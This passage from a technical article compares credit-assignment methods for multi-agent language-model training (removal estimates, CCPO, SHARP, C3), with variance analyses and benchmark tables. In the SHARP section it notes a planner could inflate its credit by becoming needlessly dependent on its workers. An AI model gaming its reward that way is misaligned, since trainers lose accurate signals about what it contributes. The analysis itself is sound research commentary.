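For larger teams, Ben-Gal and Tong used a router that picks uniformly at random, which keeps $p_j$ from becoming very small. They also used agreement between answers as the prediction in the doubly robust removal estimate. For one of the two roles they measured, the estimate's noise relative to shared reward before training was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. It was slightly lower for the other role.

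A simplified version of the setup explains most of this. Suppose each of $n$ agents is right half the time, the model always predicts 0.5, and agents with shared reward receive $G-0.5$. Shared reward does not get noisier as the team grows, because $G$ is still the score of one answer. But an agent affects $G$ only when the router picks it, so the useful part of its signal shrinks as $1/n$. The mean square of the removal estimate is $1/(n-1)$ times that of shared reward, a ratio of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.125 for teams of 3, 6 and 9 agents.

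By the two-standard-deviation test, an agent with shared reward needs $4(n^2-1)$ episodes, which is 32 in a team of three and 320 in a team of nine. Dilution is therefore worse here than in the plus-or-minus-one game, where the number of episodes grew only linearly. With the removal estimate, the agent needs 14 episodes in a team of three and about 37 in a team of nine, so the growth is roughly linear again. The number still grows because each agent's answer gets a mark in only one episode out of $n$.

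In the training experiment, each team had three untrained agents and three copies of each of two trainable agents. The copies started out identical, and each learned from a different signal. This let Ben-Gal and Tong compare signals within a team, where all the copies faced the same problems, picks and marks. They trained 21 teams for 500 updates each. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

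| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

At the three lowest learning rates, which formed the planned test, the removal estimate beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Its best learning rate was twice that of shared reward. Much of its average lead came from the rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, where four of the ten copies trained with shared reward collapsed and none trained with the removal estimate did. With each signal at its own best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, but the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 20 points.

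The removal estimate did better than winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not a clear advantage (p = 0.071). A random router ignores the answers, so winner-take-all is unbiased here and works as a local reward. In the simplified version, rewarding only the selected agent with $G-0.5$ would require $4(n-1)$ episodes, or 32 for nine agents, slightly fewer than the removal estimate would require. The agents in this experiment did not interact, which is the easiest case for a local reward.

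The comparison between copies also can't show how well a team would do if all nine agents learned from the same signal. Ben-Gal and Tong measured noise with a router that favours common answers and found that, with nine agents, the removal estimate had 0.16 to 0.20 times as much noise as shared reward, but they did not train teams with that router.

### Removing the first message

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses removal to assign credit in a pipeline of two models. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's reward is the team's score minus the score of this solo answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when only the joint attempt succeeds, −1 when only the solo attempt succeeds, and 0 when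 both succeed or both fail. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a combination of the team and solo scores.

A theorem in the paper shows that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's expected gradient unchanged. Without further shaping or normalization of the reward, CCPO can therefore help the Thinker only by reducing noise, although the paper presents it partly as a cure for free-riding.

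On the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than shared reward for four base models trained with GRPO. With a different optimizer, it scored 1.4 points higher for one model and 2.6 points lower for another. Each result comes from a single training run, and most of the scores have a standard error of about two points because the test has only 500 problems. On the 40 problems of AMC23, CCPO under GRPO scored between 12.5 points lower and 15 points higher than shared reward. CCPO also used extra solo attempts and marking, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

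There may also have been little credit to assign, since removing the Thinker from three of the trained teams lowered their MATH500 scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

### Masking one worker at a time

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner and workers. The planner splits a question into subtasks, and the workers carry them out with tools such as web search. All are the same language model with different instructions. Each receives the shared reward, plus credit for its own contribution and a small reward for valid tool use.

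SHARP masks one worker's output, checks whether the final answer is still right, and uses the change as that worker's credit. Although it is named after the Shapley value, it does not average over groups of agents. In one published example, a search worker found the correct figure of 92% for a historical question. With that output masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned a credit of 1.

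The planner's credit is the average of its workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant. This is not $G$ minus a baseline, and it can be misaligned. A planner gets credit if it needed its worker to reach the correct answer but none if it would have reached that answer without help, so it could increase its credit by becoming dependent on its workers.

Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best method that gave every agent the shared reward. On MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. With 200 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Accuracy was 47.60% when only the planner received the extra credit and 48.00% when only the workers did.

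Computing the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% less text per question. Even after training, only about 13% of worker calls helped and 4% did harm, so masking a call made no difference to the answer in more than 80% of cases.

### Rerunning everything after a message

Removing a message changes what all later agents read, and they may never have seen an empty message in training. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called C3, which replaces the message with others that the same agent might have written. C3 reruns the rest of the team after each alternative and assigns credit by comparing that alternative's average score with the average of the others. The credit is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the later agents. It may be biased if an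 agent has changed something outside the conversation that the developer can't restore, such as a live database.

If C3 spends $B$ reruns on $m$ alternatives at one point in the conversation, the noise variance of each credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2m^2}{B(m-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final mark after a given message. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, this is $\sigma^2/3$. The formula does not contain the number of agents, and Chen and colleagues found that it predicted the noise to within 10% in six workflows with 2 to 10 messages.

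The credits still became much less reliable in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives for the first message. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. With ten agents, the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final mark. The variance of the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain, while the noise variance of a four-rerun average rose from 0.023 to 0.049. Matching the two-agent chain's reliability with ten agents would take roughly 100 reruns per alternative in each half, instead of two.

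A workflow with four turns scored 0.46 but a chain of three agents scored only 0.16, so length was not the only cause. Later agents' reliance on the first message also seems to matter.

Reruns also require a lot of computation in long chains. With four alternatives and 16 reruns at every step, the agents in a ten-agent chain would write about 760 extra messages per problem if the steps shared no reruns, compared with ten messages in a single run.

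Chen and colleagues trained only a two-agent team. With answers limited to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500 over five runs, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents the same score and 69.3% for multi-agent PPO. In a second test, with a 2,048-token limit and one trained model per method, C3 improved the average over four benchmarks by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for multi-agent PPO. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens in that test because it reran only the messages after each replacement.
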